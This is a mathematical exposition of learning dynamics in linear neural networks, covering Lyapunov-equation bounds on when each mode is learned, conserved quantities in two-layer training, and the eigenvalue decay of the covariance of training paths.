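If the inputs are correlated, the principal axes of $\Sigma_{xx}$ may not match the right singular vectors of $\Sigma_{yx}$. When they don't match, the term $W\Sigma_{xx}$ in the gradient mixes the modes, so learning one mode changes how another grows, even if the initial weights are aligned with $\Sigma_{yx}$.

This term is negligible while $W$ is small. At first, therefore, the singular values of $\Sigma_{yx}$ set the growth rates, whatever the input covariance. The mixing begins when the first component becomes large. For example, suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the target map multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 2. Then

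$$\Sigma_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{yx} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the singular values of $\Sigma_{yx}$ are about 4.84 and 1.24. From small weights, the first component begins to grow along the input direction $(0.84, 0.54)$. The best rank-one fit uses the direction $(0.99, 0.15)$ instead, so the component has to turn by about 24 degrees as it grows. At that fit, the loss has fallen from 10 to about 1.39. The remaining gradient has a singular value of 1.35, which replaces 1.24 as the growth rate of the second component's weights.

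In this example the order survives, but neither component the network learns is exactly a mode of $\Sigma_{yx}$. The second component depends on what the first leaves unexplained. With more inputs and outputs, the singular values of the remaining gradient could in principle come in a different order from those of $\Sigma_{yx}$.

A change of variables extends results about saddle points from whitened to correlated inputs, but not the timeline of learning. Wendin and Altafini absorb the input covariance into the first weight matrix, which gives the loss the same form as for whitened inputs and preserves the minima and saddle points. However, this change also stretches the weights, and gradient flow keeps its form only under rotations.

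Li and colleagues and Jacot and colleagues prove results about the first step that apply to broad classes of losses, including squared loss with correlated inputs, if the largest singular value of the gradient at zero is unique. Gidel and colleagues prove the whole sequence for inputs that are nearly aligned with the task, but the misalignment they allow goes to zero as the initial weights shrink. Tu and colleagues set up their two-layer equation for a general cost on the product matrix, so it should extend to correlated inputs, with $\Sigma_{yx} - W\Sigma_{xx}$ in place of $\Sigma_{yx} - W$. It does not separate the modes, so it gives no half-learning times.

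Exact solutions usually assume whitened inputs, which rules out correlations between them. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) describes whitening as common in the analysis of linear networks and uses it for its own convergence results. Dominé and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot describe the dynamics exactly without this assumption. They cite a 2024 analysis that found a similar transition between lazy and rich learning without whitening, but it studied networks with one output, which again have only one mode.

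The evidence from simulations is also limited. Bordelon and Pehlevan's structured inputs have unequal variances but are uncorrelated, and the network again has one output. Gidel and colleagues trained an autoencoder on correlated inputs and saw clear steps, but an autoencoder's modes always match the principal axes of its inputs. Their measurements on real images suggest that the mismatch between modes and principal axes is small for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and larger for ImageNet.

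## How can a Lyapunov equation bound each eigenvalue at a given time?

In a two-layer network with a symmetric target, the inverse of the product of the weight matrices obeys a linear differential Lyapunov equation. The solution shows that each eigenvalue of the product stays between two logistic curves. The curves depend only on the target and on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the initial product, so the bound holds even if the weights are not aligned with the task. If the curves are close enough together, they also guarantee the order in which the network learns its modes.

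### Lyapunov equations and Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov functions and Lyapunov equations are different tools, both named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who studied the stability of motion in the 1890s. A Lyapunov function is a number, computed from the state of a system, that never increases as the system runs. The training loss is one, because under gradient flow it falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Such functions help prove that a system converges. *Convergence Analysis for Principal Component Flows* (Yoshizawa, Helmke and Starkov, 2001) uses one to find where several algorithms for principal component analysis converge. But knowing that the loss falls is not enough to work out when the network learns each mode.

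A Lyapunov equation is a linear equation for an unknown matrix $X$. Simoncini (2015), in *The Lyapunov Matrix Equation. Matrix Analysis from a Computational Perspective*, writes it as $AX + XA^\top = D$, with $A$ and $D$ known. It has exactly one solution for every $D$ if $A$ and $-A$ share no eigenvalue. Stillfjord (2018), in *Singular Value Decay of Operator-Valued Differential Lyapunov and Riccati Equations*, studies the differential version, in which the unknown matrix changes over time at a rate that is linear in the matrix. If the linear system $dx/dt = Ax$ is stable, solving the Lyapunov equation $A^\top K + KA = -I$ for $K$ gives a Lyapunov function, $x^\top K x$.

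### The symmetric network

Take whitened inputs and a correlation matrix $C$ that is symmetric, with positive eigenvalues $c_1 > c_2 > \dots > c_n$ and eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$. If the first weight matrix starts as the transpose of the second, gradient flow keeps it that way. Write $P$ for the second matrix and $X = PP^\top$ for the product. Then

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = (C - X)P, \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = CX + XC - 2X^2 .$$

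With a single mode, the equation for $X$ is the logistic equation $dx/dt = 2x(c - x)$. The weights are always balanced but need not be aligned with $C$. The running example belongs to this class and starts at $X(0) = 0.001\,I$.

The same equation arises from principal component flows, which are differential equations whose solutions settle on the principal components of a data set or on the subspace they span. The best known is Erkki Oja's flow,

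$$\frac{dU}{dt} = (I - UU^\top)\,CU ,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the data. Substituting $P = C^{1/2}U$ turns it into the network's equation for $P$. Yan, Helmke and Moore (1994), in *Global Analysis of Ojas Flow for Neural Networks*, proved that Oja's flow converges exponentially to an equilibrium from any starting point. *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) starts from the network's version, which it calls "Oja-like", and derives the same quadratic equation for $2PP^\top$.

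### A linear equation for the inverse

Suppose $X(0)$ is invertible, and let $Z = X^{-1}$. Differentiating $XZ = I$ gives $dZ/dt = -Z\,(dX/dt)\,Z$. Substituting the equation for $X$ cancels the quadratic term and leaves

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = -(CZ + ZC) + 2I .$$

This is a differential Lyapunov equation. Its only steady state is $Z = C^{-1}$, which corresponds to a fully trained network. The difference $Z - C^{-1}$ obeys the same equation without the constant term, so

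$$Z(t) = C^{-1} + e^{-Ct}\left(X(0)^{-1} - C^{-1}\right)e^{-Ct},$$

where $e^{-Ct}$ has the same eigenvectors as $C$ and eigenvalues $e^{-c_kt}$. Separating the effect of the initial weights from that of the target gives

$$Z(t) = e^{-Ct}X(0)^{-1}e^{-Ct} + 2\int_0^t e^{-2C\tau}\,d\tau .$$

Inverting $Z(t)$ gives the formula of Braun and colleagues for two initially linked modes. Such closed forms are well established. *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models* (Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues, 2021) used conservation laws to solve two-layer dynamics and connected matrix factorization with Riccati equations. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (Min and Vidal, 2025) solved the symmetric equation without using $X(0)^{-1}$, so the solution also covers singular $X(0)$.

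### Comparing matrices

To turn the solution into a bound, we need a way to compare symmetric matrices. In the Loewner order, $A \preceq B$ means that $B - A$ has no negative eigenvalues or, equivalently, that $x^\top A x \le x^\top B x$ for every vector $x$. Some pairs are not comparable, such as the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 3) and (2, 2).

The bound uses three properties of this order:

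- If $A \preceq B$, then $SAS^\top \preceq SBS^\top$ for any matrix $S$.
- If $A$ and $B$ are positive definite and $A \preceq B$, then $B^{-1} \preceq A^{-1}$.
- If $A \preceq B$, then the $k$-th largest eigenvalue of $A$ is at most the $k$-th largest eigenvalue of $B$.

Squaring can destroy the order. For instance,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \preceq B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{but} \qquad B^2 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

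has a negative eigenvalue. The equation for $X$ contains a square and the equation for its inverse does not, which makes the inverse easier to bound.

### The two-sided bound

Suppose all eigenvalues of $X(0)$ lie between two positive numbers, $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$. Then $e_{\min}I \preceq X(0) \preceq e_{\max}I$. Inverting reverses the order, and multiplying by $e^{-Ct}$ on both sides preserves it:

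$$\frac{1}{e_{\max}}e^{-2Ct} \;\preceq\; e^{-Ct}X(0)^{-1}e^{-Ct} \;\preceq\; \frac{1}{e_{\min}}e^{-2Ct} .$$

Adding the integral to all three expressions puts $Z(t)$ in the middle. Inverting again gives $X_{\min}(t) \preceq X(t) \preceq X_{\max}(t)$, where the outer matrices are the products that training would reach from $e_{\min}I$ and $e_{\max}I$. A multiple of the identity is aligned with every target, so each mode of these two matrices follows a logistic curve,

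$$\ell_k(t; e) = \frac{c_k}{1 + \left(\dfrac{c_k}{e} - 1\right)e^{-2c_kt}} ,$$

with $e = e_{\min}$ or $e = e_{\max}$. Curves that start from the same $e$ do not cross afterwards, because a larger $c_k$ always gives a higher curve. The $k$-th largest eigenvalue of each outer matrix is therefore the curve for $c_k$, and

$$\ell_k(t; e_{\min}) \;\le\; \lambda_k(X(t)) \;\le\; \ell_k(t; e_{\max}) .$$

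Setting $x = u_k$ in the definition of the order shows that the strength of mode $k$, $u_k^\top X(t)u_k$, obeys the same two inequalities. The eigenvalues of $X$ can differ from the mode strengths while the eigenvectors of $X$ are still turning towards those of $C$, but both must stay between the curves. The size of the link between two modes is at most the geometric mean of the distances between each mode's upper and lower curves.

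### The bound in numbers

Let $C$ have eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, and suppose $X(0)$ has eigenvalues between 0.001 and 0.01 and any eigenvectors. Each mode reaches half its final strength between the time its upper curve does and the time its lower curve does. The table gives this window for each mode, along with the bounds at two times.

| Eigenvalue of $C$ | Half-learning window | Bounds at $t = 1.2$ | Bounds at $t = 2$ |
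|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 to 1.04 | 3.15 to 3.89 | 3.998 to 4.000 |
| 2 | 1.32 to 1.90 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 1.20 to 1.87 |
| 1 | 2.30 to 3.45 | 0.011 to 0.100 | 0.05 to 0.36 |

The windows do not overlap, so the network must learn the three modes in order of strength. For small initial weights, each window is about $\ln(e_{\max}/e_{\min})/(2c_k)$ wide. In the running example, $e_{\min} = e_{\max}$, so each window shrinks to a single time.

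In the earlier two-mode example with an initial link, the initial matrix had eigenvalues 0.0005 and 0.0015, and the task had singular values 4 and 2. For these values, the formulas give windows of 0.99 to 1.12 and 1.80 to 2.07 for the half-learning times. The exact times, 1.04 and 1.97, lie inside these windows.

### When the windows overlap

The windows of two neighbouring modes stay apart if the slowest possible start for the stronger mode still beats the fastest possible start for the weaker one:

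$$\frac{1}{c_k}\ln\left(\frac{c_k}{e_{\min}} - 1\right) < \frac{1}{c_{k+1}}\ln\left(\frac{c_{k+1}}{e_{\max}} - 1\right).$$

If this fails, the order is no longer guaranteed. With $e_{\max} = 0.01$ and eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, $e_{\min}$ must be above about 0.0001 to separate the first two windows and above about 0.0002 to separate the last two. At the second limit, $e_{\max}$ is 49 times $e_{\min}$, the same ratio of starting strengths that earlier reversed the order of two aligned modes. The condition cannot be relaxed without more information about the start, because if it fails strictly, an aligned start with the stronger mode at $e_{\min}$ and the weaker one at $e_{\max}$ makes the weaker mode reach half-learning first.

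The initial eigenvalues can differ much less when the eigenvalues being learned are close. For eigenvalues 2.2 and 2 with $e_{\max} = 0.01$, the guarantee holds only if $e_{\min}$ is above about 0.0065, so the initial eigenvalues can differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

Scaling down the initial weights moves the windows apart without widening them much. For eigenvalues 2 and 1, and a large ratio $r = e_{\max}/e_{\min}$, the windows separate once $e_{\max}$ is below about $1/(2r)$. The width of the hidden layer strongly affects $r$. If $P$ is a $100 \times 400$ matrix of independent normal entries, $r$ is about 9, and an $e_{\max}$ of 0.05 is small enough. If $P$ is $100 \times 100$, its smallest singular value is close to zero and $r$ is typically around 100,000, so the windows are guaranteed to separate only when $e_{\max}$ is at most a few millionths.

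Min and Vidal also prove that learning is sequential from any invertible initial matrix if the nonzero eigenvalues of the target are distinct and the initial weights are small enough. Their theorem gives a time interval in which $X$ is within a chosen tolerance of the best rank-$k$ fit. They treat random weights as a further step that requires a probabilistic bound on the eigenvalues of the initial matrix.

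The two-sided bound gives a similar result with smaller constants. At time $t$, the largest singular value of the difference between $X$ and the best rank-$k$ fit is at most the larger of the greatest shortfall of any of the first $k$ lower curves from its target and the height of the upper curve for mode $k+1$. For eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, a tenfold spread in the initial eigenvalues and a tolerance of 0.1, the two-sided bound requires $e_{\min}$ below about $7 \times 10^{-7}$, while the constants in Min and Vidal's theorem require it to be below about $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

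Disjoint windows alone do not make the product close to low rank. With initial eigenvalues between 0.001 and 0.01, the upper bound on the distance to the rank-one fit is smallest at $t \approx 1.21$, where it is about 0.78. With initial eigenvalues a million times smaller, the minimum is about 0.012, at $t \approx 3.49$.

### Narrow layers and missing modes

If the hidden layer has fewer units than the target has modes, $X(0)$ is singular and its smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the lower curves stay at zero. The upper bound still holds, because we can add a tiny multiple of the identity to $X(0)$, apply the bound and let the addition shrink to zero. The network therefore cannot learn a mode earlier than its upper curve allows, but it may never learn that mode.

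Extra hidden units do not help if they duplicate each other. *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices* (Tsuzuki and Ohki, 2025) gives an example in which two columns start and stay identical, so the matrix keeps rank one. Yoshizawa and colleagues prove that a broader family of principal component flows preserves rank. In the network, if $u_k^\top P$ starts at zero, it stays at zero, and the network never learns mode $k$.

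Such starts are exceptional. Tsuzuki and Ohki cite earlier results showing that if the eigenvalues are distinct, Oja's flow with $r$ columns finds the $r$ strongest directions from almost every start. The gaps between eigenvalues affect how fast the flow converges. With two hidden units and eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, the remaining weights on the third mode eventually shrink at rate $2 - 1 = 1$. Liu and Liu (2022), in *Convergence of Oja's online principal component flow*, found a similar dependence in a flow that extracts the principal directions individually. For the same eigenvalues, they guarantee rates of 2, 1 and 1 for the three directions.

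If the target has a zero eigenvalue, the bound needs only a small change. The corresponding logistic curve becomes $e/(1 + 2et)$, which starts at $e$ and falls very slowly. For example, a spurious mode that starts at 0.01 takes 50 units of time to halve. *Stability properties of gradient flow dynamics for the symmetric low-rank matrix factorization* (2024) reports this slower-than-exponential convergence in a simulation with a rank-4 target and eight columns in $P$.

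### Non-symmetric and deeper networks

The bound extends to some non-symmetric targets. If the weights start in the form that Braun and colleagues' formula requires, their product is symmetric in the singular directions of the task, and the same argument applies with the singular values in place of $c_k$. A general initialization does not have this form.

For other non-symmetric networks, the Riccati equation for the stacked weights replaces the equation for $X$. When the weights are balanced, the stacked matrix is always singular, so it cannot be inverted.

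Depth causes a separate problem. For an aligned and balanced mode at depth $L$, the inverse strength $z = 1/a$ obeys

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -Ls\,z^{2/L} + L\,z^{2/L-1} ,$$

which is linear only at $L = 2$.

### Conserved lower bounds for two-layer networks

Non-symmetric two-layer networks still have a conserved lower bound, although it limits the speed of learning instead of individual eigenvalues. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, derived it in October 2026 from the covariance of the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights. With weights scaled to absorb their factor of one over the width, this covariance is the same matrix that Fukumizu's method follows:

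$$K = \begin{pmatrix} W_1^\top W_1 & W_1^\top W_2^\top \\ W_2W_1 & W_2W_2^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $E$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2W_1$. For squared loss and whitened inputs, this is the product minus $\Sigma_{yx}$. Gradient flow gives a closed equation for $K$:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = -(GK + KG), \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & E^\top \\ E & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The equation for $K$ resembles a Lyapunov equation without a constant term, but it is nonlinear because $G$ depends on $K$. Its solution still has the form $K(t) = \Phi(t)K(0)\Phi(t)^\top$ for an invertible matrix $\Phi(t)$.

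Let $J$ be the diagonal matrix with $+1$ for every input coordinate and $-1$ for every output coordinate. Since $GJ + JG = 0$, the matrix $\Phi J\Phi^\top$ stays equal to $J$. It follows that the eigenvalues of $JK$ never change. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of $W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$, the matrix that measures the imbalance between the layers. For any number $a$, moreover,

$$K(t) - aJ = \Phi(t)\left(K(0) - aJ\right)\Phi(t)^\top ,$$

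so an initial inequality $aJ \preceq K(0)$ holds throughout training. Let $a_+$ be the largest nonnegative $a$ for which $aJ \preceq K(0)$, and $a_-$ the largest for which $-aJ \preceq K(0)$. The diagonal blocks of these inequalities give

$$W_1(t)^\top W_1(t) \succeq a_+I, \qquad W_2(t)W_2(t)^\top \succeq a_-I .$$

These blocks determine how fast the product can change, so training cannot stall while the sum $g = a_+ + a_-$ is positive and the loss is above its minimum. Zhang and Peyré prove that the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\kappa gt}$, where the constant $\kappa$ relates the squared gradient to the excess loss. It equals 1 for squared loss with whitened inputs, and the smallest positive eigenvalue of the input covariance if the inputs are correlated.

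If $K(0) = \sigma^2I$, then $g = 2\sigma^2$ and the guaranteed rate is $4\sigma^2\kappa$. This rate can be very pessimistic when the initial weights are small. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, whitened inputs and singular values 4, 2 and 1, the theorem guarantees only that the loss halves by $t \approx 173$. Solving the equations for the individual modes gives half-learning times of about 1.12, 2.07 and 3.80. The guaranteed rate has to hold while the weights are near zero and learning is slow, so it doesn't account for the faster learning that follows.

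Balanced weights make $g$ zero, so the theorem gives no rate for the running example or for the symmetric networks above. For example, in a network with one input and one output, if the incoming and outgoing weights each have variance 1 across neurons and their correlation is $r$, both margins equal $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which is zero when the two sets of weights match exactly. Such a network can still converge, unless the product of its weights starts at zero or with the wrong sign.

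The overall size of the weights is not enough to guarantee a rate of learning. Zhang and Peyré construct initializations with the same total variance and initial loss, but only a small variance $\delta$ in the direction needed to learn the mode. Reaching half the target takes a time of at least $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/(2\delta))$. This bound grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0, and at $\delta = 0$ the network never learns the mode.

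With independent normal weights of equal variance, a finite network keeps any chosen fraction of the guaranteed rate with high probability if its width is proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs. A much narrower network can lose the guarantee because $g$ can be zero, although it may still converge. This almost certainly happens when $D$ is large in a network with $D$ inputs, one output and at most $D/16$ hidden units. Zhang and Peyré also prove exponential convergence for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps.

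Their extension to deeper networks requires skip connections, which add each layer's output to its input. The same conservation law then holds in every layer, but the proof requires the layer updates to stay bounded during training. These updates are divided by the number of layers. If their norms before this division never exceed $B$, the guaranteed rate in a very deep network is the average over layers of the two-layer rate, multiplied by $e^{-2B}$, which is about 0.14 at $B = 1$.

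## How fast do the eigenvalues of a whole training path decay?

For a one-layer linear model, the main eigenvalues that describe a whole training path shrink roughly exponentially with their index. Mao and colleagues proved this in 2025 by treating part of the path's covariance as a Gramian, a sum over time that solves a Lyapunov equation. Their bound does not hold for networks that learn one mode at a time. With whitened inputs, a one-layer path is a straight line, but a two-layer path bends each time the network learns a mode. The third eigenvalue of the running example's path is more than six times the one-layer bound.

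### Many networks, few directions

An image classifier assigns a probability to every class for every training image. Together, these probabilities are one point in a space of predictions, and training moves the point along a path. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, this space has 450,000 dimensions. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compared the paths of networks with different architectures, optimizers and regularization, and found that they all lie close to a set with very few dimensions.

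Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) report in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that a two-dimensional map of these paths captures 71% of the structure of the pairwise distances between points, and 50 dimensions capture 98%. The networks have 0.6 million to 50 million weights. The percentages come from a variant of principal component analysis for probability distributions, so they are not shares of variance in the usual sense.

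Mao and colleagues attribute this result to the task rather than to limited flexibility, because deep networks can fit even random labels. Linear models trained on the same images follow similar paths, and a map built from them alone represents the whole collection almost as well as one built from all the models. Mao and colleagues therefore analyze linear regression, where they can calculate the path's covariance exactly.

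### The covariance of a path

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, one output and more weights than examples. Let $r_t$ be the vector of residuals after $t$ steps and $y$ the vector of targets, both divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $x_i^\top x_j/n$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the input covariance. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

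$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta K)\,r_t .$$

The residual shrinks at a fixed rate along each eigenvector of $K$. Mao and colleagues assume that $\eta$ is below $1/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K$, so the residual never overshoots zero.

Now train many copies of the model from random initial weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$, and collect the residuals from the first $T$ steps of every copy. With $D = I - \eta K$, the covariance of all these points is

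$$P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D^t yy^\top D^t \;+\; \frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D^{2t}K \;-\; \bar r\,\bar r^\top .$$

The first sum, the target part, describes the path a model would follow from zero weights. The second, the initialization part, describes how far the copies spread around that path. The last term subtracts the mean residual $\bar r$ and has rank one. It can lower an eigenvalue of the two sums combined, but never below the next one down, so Mao and colleagues concentrate on the sums.

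Without the factor $1/T$, the target part is a Gramian,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D^t yy^\top D^t .$$

Control engineers use Gramians to find the directions in which an input can easily move a system. If training continues forever, $DGD$ is the same sum without its first term, so

$$DGD - G + yy^\top = 0 .$$

This is a discrete algebraic Lyapunov equation. The previous section used a differential Lyapunov equation to bound eigenvalues at a fixed time, whereas $G$ adds up the whole path. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ belongs to the direction that accounts for most of the path. If the eigenvalues decay fast, a few directions account for nearly all of it.

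### Why a low-rank forcing term gives fast decay

The known matrix in a Lyapunov equation is called the forcing term. In the equation above it is $yy^\top$, which has rank one. The solution $G$ usually has full rank, but most of its eigenvalues are tiny. The reason is easiest to explain for the continuous equation

$$HX + XH = Q ,$$

where $H$ is symmetric with eigenvalues between $a$ and $b$, both positive, and $Q$ has rank $m$. For any positive number $p$, multiplying out the products gives

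$$(H + pI)X(H + pI) - (H - pI)X(H - pI) = 2pQ .$$

Multiplying by $(H + pI)^{-1}$ on both sides then gives

$$X = SXS + 2p\,(H + pI)^{-1}Q\,(H + pI)^{-1}, \qquad S = (H - pI)(H + pI)^{-1} .$$

The last term in the formula for $X$ has rank at most $m$, so $X$ differs from a matrix of rank at most $m$ only by $SXS$. Every eigenvalue of $S$ has absolute value less than 1. Choosing $p = \sqrt{ab}$ makes these absolute values at most $(\sqrt{b/a} - 1)/(\sqrt{b/a} + 1)$, so the $(m+1)$-th eigenvalue of $X$ is at most the square of this bound times the first eigenvalue.

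For example, take $H$ diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and $Q = qq^\top$ with $q = (1, 2)$. The bound on the second eigenvalue is $(1/3)^2 = 1/9$ of the first. The solution is

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, so the bound is exact here.

Repeating the step with different values of $p$ removes another $m$ dimensions each time and shrinks the remainder further. Penzl (2000), in *Eigenvalue Decay Bounds for Solutions of Lyapunov Equations*, used this method to prove that

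$$\frac{\lambda_{mk+1}(X)}{\lambda_1(X)} \le \left(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{(b/a)^{(2j+1)/(2k)} - 1}{(b/a)^{(2j+1)/(2k)} + 1}\right)^2 .$$

Penzl chose values of $p$ that make the formula simple but are not the best possible. Beckermann and Townsend (2016), in *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure*, used the best ones, which Yegor Zolotarev's nineteenth-century work on rational functions provides. Their bound can be written as

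$$\frac{\lambda_{mk+1}(X)}{\lambda_1(X)} \le 4\rho^{-2k}, \qquad \rho = \exp\left(\frac{\pi^2}{2\ln(4b/a)}\right).$$

The ratio $b/a$ appears only inside a logarithm, so even a badly conditioned $H$ allows fairly fast decay. *Conditioning of solutions to the Sylvester equation* (2026) uses the same logarithm to show how close the solution of such an equation must be to a singular matrix.

The exponential rate goes to zero as $b/a$ goes to infinity, but some decay can remain. Stillfjord studied differential Lyapunov equations for heat flow and similar systems, where the coefficient is an operator with no largest eigenvalue. Under some technical conditions, if the forcing has finite rank and the solution starts at zero, the solution's $k$-th singular value shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma\sqrt{k}}$ for some positive $\gamma$.

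Symmetry matters more than the size of $b/a$. Without it, the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix do not determine how fast the solution's eigenvalues decay. Baker, Embree and Sabino (2015), in *Fast Singular Value Decay for Lyapunov Solutions with Nonnormal Coefficients*, give a two-by-two example with the coefficient

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & h \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are $-1$ for every $h$. For $h$ between 0 and 2, the second eigenvalue of the solution can be as large as $h^2/4$ times the first, so at $h = 2$ there may be no decay. For larger $h$, this limit falls as $4/h^2$. Gradient descent on a linear model avoids this problem because $K$ is symmetric.

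### The bound for the target part

Mao and colleagues' Lemma 1 applies the bound of Beckermann and Townsend to $G$. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number of $K$, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Then

$$\frac{\lambda_{1+2i}(G)}{\lambda_1(G)} < 4\rho^{-2i}, \qquad \rho = \exp\left(\frac{\pi^2}{2\ln(8\kappa - 4)}\right).$$

The proof has four steps:

1. **Write an equation for a finite path.** After $T$ steps, $DGD$ lacks the first term of the sum but has an extra term at the end. With $z = D^T y$, the targets after $T$ rounds of shrinking, this gives $DGD - G + yy^\top - zz^\top = 0$. The forcing term now has rank two.
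2. **Turn it into a continuous equation.** Define $H = (I + D)^{-1}(I - D)$, a substitution known as the Cayley transform. The same $G$ then solves $HG + GH = Q$, where $Q = \frac{1}{2}(I + H)(yy^\top - zz^\top)(I + H)$ also has rank at most two.
3. **Find the range of eigenvalues.** An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $K$ becomes $\eta\lambda/(2 - \eta\lambda)$ in $H$. Because $\eta\lambda$ is always below 1, the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is at most $2\kappa - 1$ times the smallest.
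4. **Apply the bound** with $m = 2$ and $b/a = 2\kappa - 1$.

In the appendix, Mao and colleagues write the forcing term as $BB^\top$. This is generally impossible for a real matrix $B$, since $yy^\top - zz^\top$ usually has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The proof still works because Beckermann and Townsend's theorem depends only on the term's rank.

The lemma covers only odd-numbered eigenvalues because the rank is two, so each round of the argument removes two dimensions. The only available bound for an even-numbered eigenvalue is the bound for the eigenvalue before it.

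The table shows the bounds for $\kappa = 10^4$ as percentages of the first eigenvalue. The last column is for infinite training time, where $z$ vanishes and the forcing term has rank one.

| Eigenvalue | Penzl's formula, rank two | Lemma 1 | Endless training, rank one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 97% | no information | 70% |
| 5th | 71% | 70% | 12% |
| 7th | 45% | 29% | 2.1% |
| 9th | 27% | 12% | 0.37% |
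| 11th | 17% | 5.1% | 0.064% |
| 21st | 1.4% | 0.064% | 0.00001% |

Lemma 1 limits the eleventh eigenvalue to about 5% of the first. Its limit for the third is 167% of the first, which is useless because the eigenvalues are in descending order and the third can't exceed the first anyway. The lemma therefore guarantees that a path's later eigenvalues are small, but it doesn't show that two or three directions dominate the path.

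In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the eigenvalues typically decay about twice as fast as the lemma requires. The change from rank two to rank one would account for a factor of exactly two in the exponent. If training has nearly converged, $z$ is small and the path is close to the endless one, so this change could plausibly explain the gap, although Mao and colleagues do not give this explanation. Beckermann and Townsend also note that bounds of this type are usually loose because they hold for any eigenvalues between $a$ and $b$, whereas any given matrix has only finitely many.

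### Steeper data can make the path bend

Mao and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues of $K$ fall geometrically, $\lambda_i = e^{-(i-1)c}$, where $c$ is the slope of the data. They call data with such a spectrum "sloppy". In CIFAR-10 images, Wikipedia text and bird recordings, they found that the eigenvalues span a very large range and are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale.

A larger $c$ makes $\kappa$ larger and so weakens Lemma 1. With $n$ examples, the bound falls roughly as $e^{-i\pi^2/(nc)}$. It seems odd that data with fewer important directions should permit a path with more of them, but the infinite Gramian explains it. Mao and colleagues draw the true weights at random with variance $\sigma_*^2$ in every direction. In the eigenvector basis of $K$, and for a small step size, the entries of $G$ are then approximately

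$$G_{ij} \approx \frac{\sigma_*^2\, g_i g_j}{2\eta\cosh\left(c(i-j)/2\right)},$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. The typical size of a diagonal entry does not depend on $i$. A direction with a small eigenvalue has a smaller target, but the model also takes longer to fit it, and the two effects cancel.

The off-diagonal entries measure how much the learning of two directions overlaps in time. At $c = 0.2$, the factor for neighbouring directions is 0.995, so the model fits them almost together and a few combinations dominate. At $c = 5$, the factor is only 0.16, so the model finishes one direction before making much progress on the next. The path then turns repeatedly, and the eigenvalues decay slowly. A one-layer model can therefore also learn directions in sequence if its inputs have very unequal variances.

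### Initial weights and training length

The initialization part needs no Lyapunov bound, because its eigenvalues have an exact formula. Without the factor $1/T$, they are

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^{2T}}{2 - \eta\lambda_i} .$$

For a direction the model has already fitted, when $\eta\lambda_i$ is small, the formula gives about $\sigma_w^2/(2\eta)$, which does not depend on $\lambda_i$. For a direction it has barely begun to fit, the formula gives about $T\sigma_w^2\lambda_i$. The spectrum is therefore nearly flat at first and then falls in proportion to the data eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The flat stretch ends near index $\ln(2\eta T)/c$. With $\eta$ close to 1 and $T = 50$, that is about 23 for $c = 0.2$ and 5 for $c = 1$.

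Longer training extends the flat stretch, so the copies of the model explore more dimensions. Data with a steeper spectrum shorten this stretch, which partly offsets the weaker bound on the target part.

Lemma 3 combines the two parts with Weyl's inequality, which bounds eigenvalue number $i + j - 1$ of a sum of two symmetric matrices by eigenvalue $i$ of one plus eigenvalue $j$ of the other. Let $k^*$ be the smaller of $\ln(2\eta T)/(2c)$ and $n/2$. For $i \le 2k^*$, the lemma gives

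$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1} \le \min\left\{1,\; 4\rho^{-(i-1)} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\eta\lVert y\rVert^2}\right\},$$

and for larger $i$

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1} \le 4\rho^{-(k^*-1)} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\eta\lVert y\rVert^2}\min\left\{1,\; 2\eta T\lambda_{i-k^*+1}\right\}.$$

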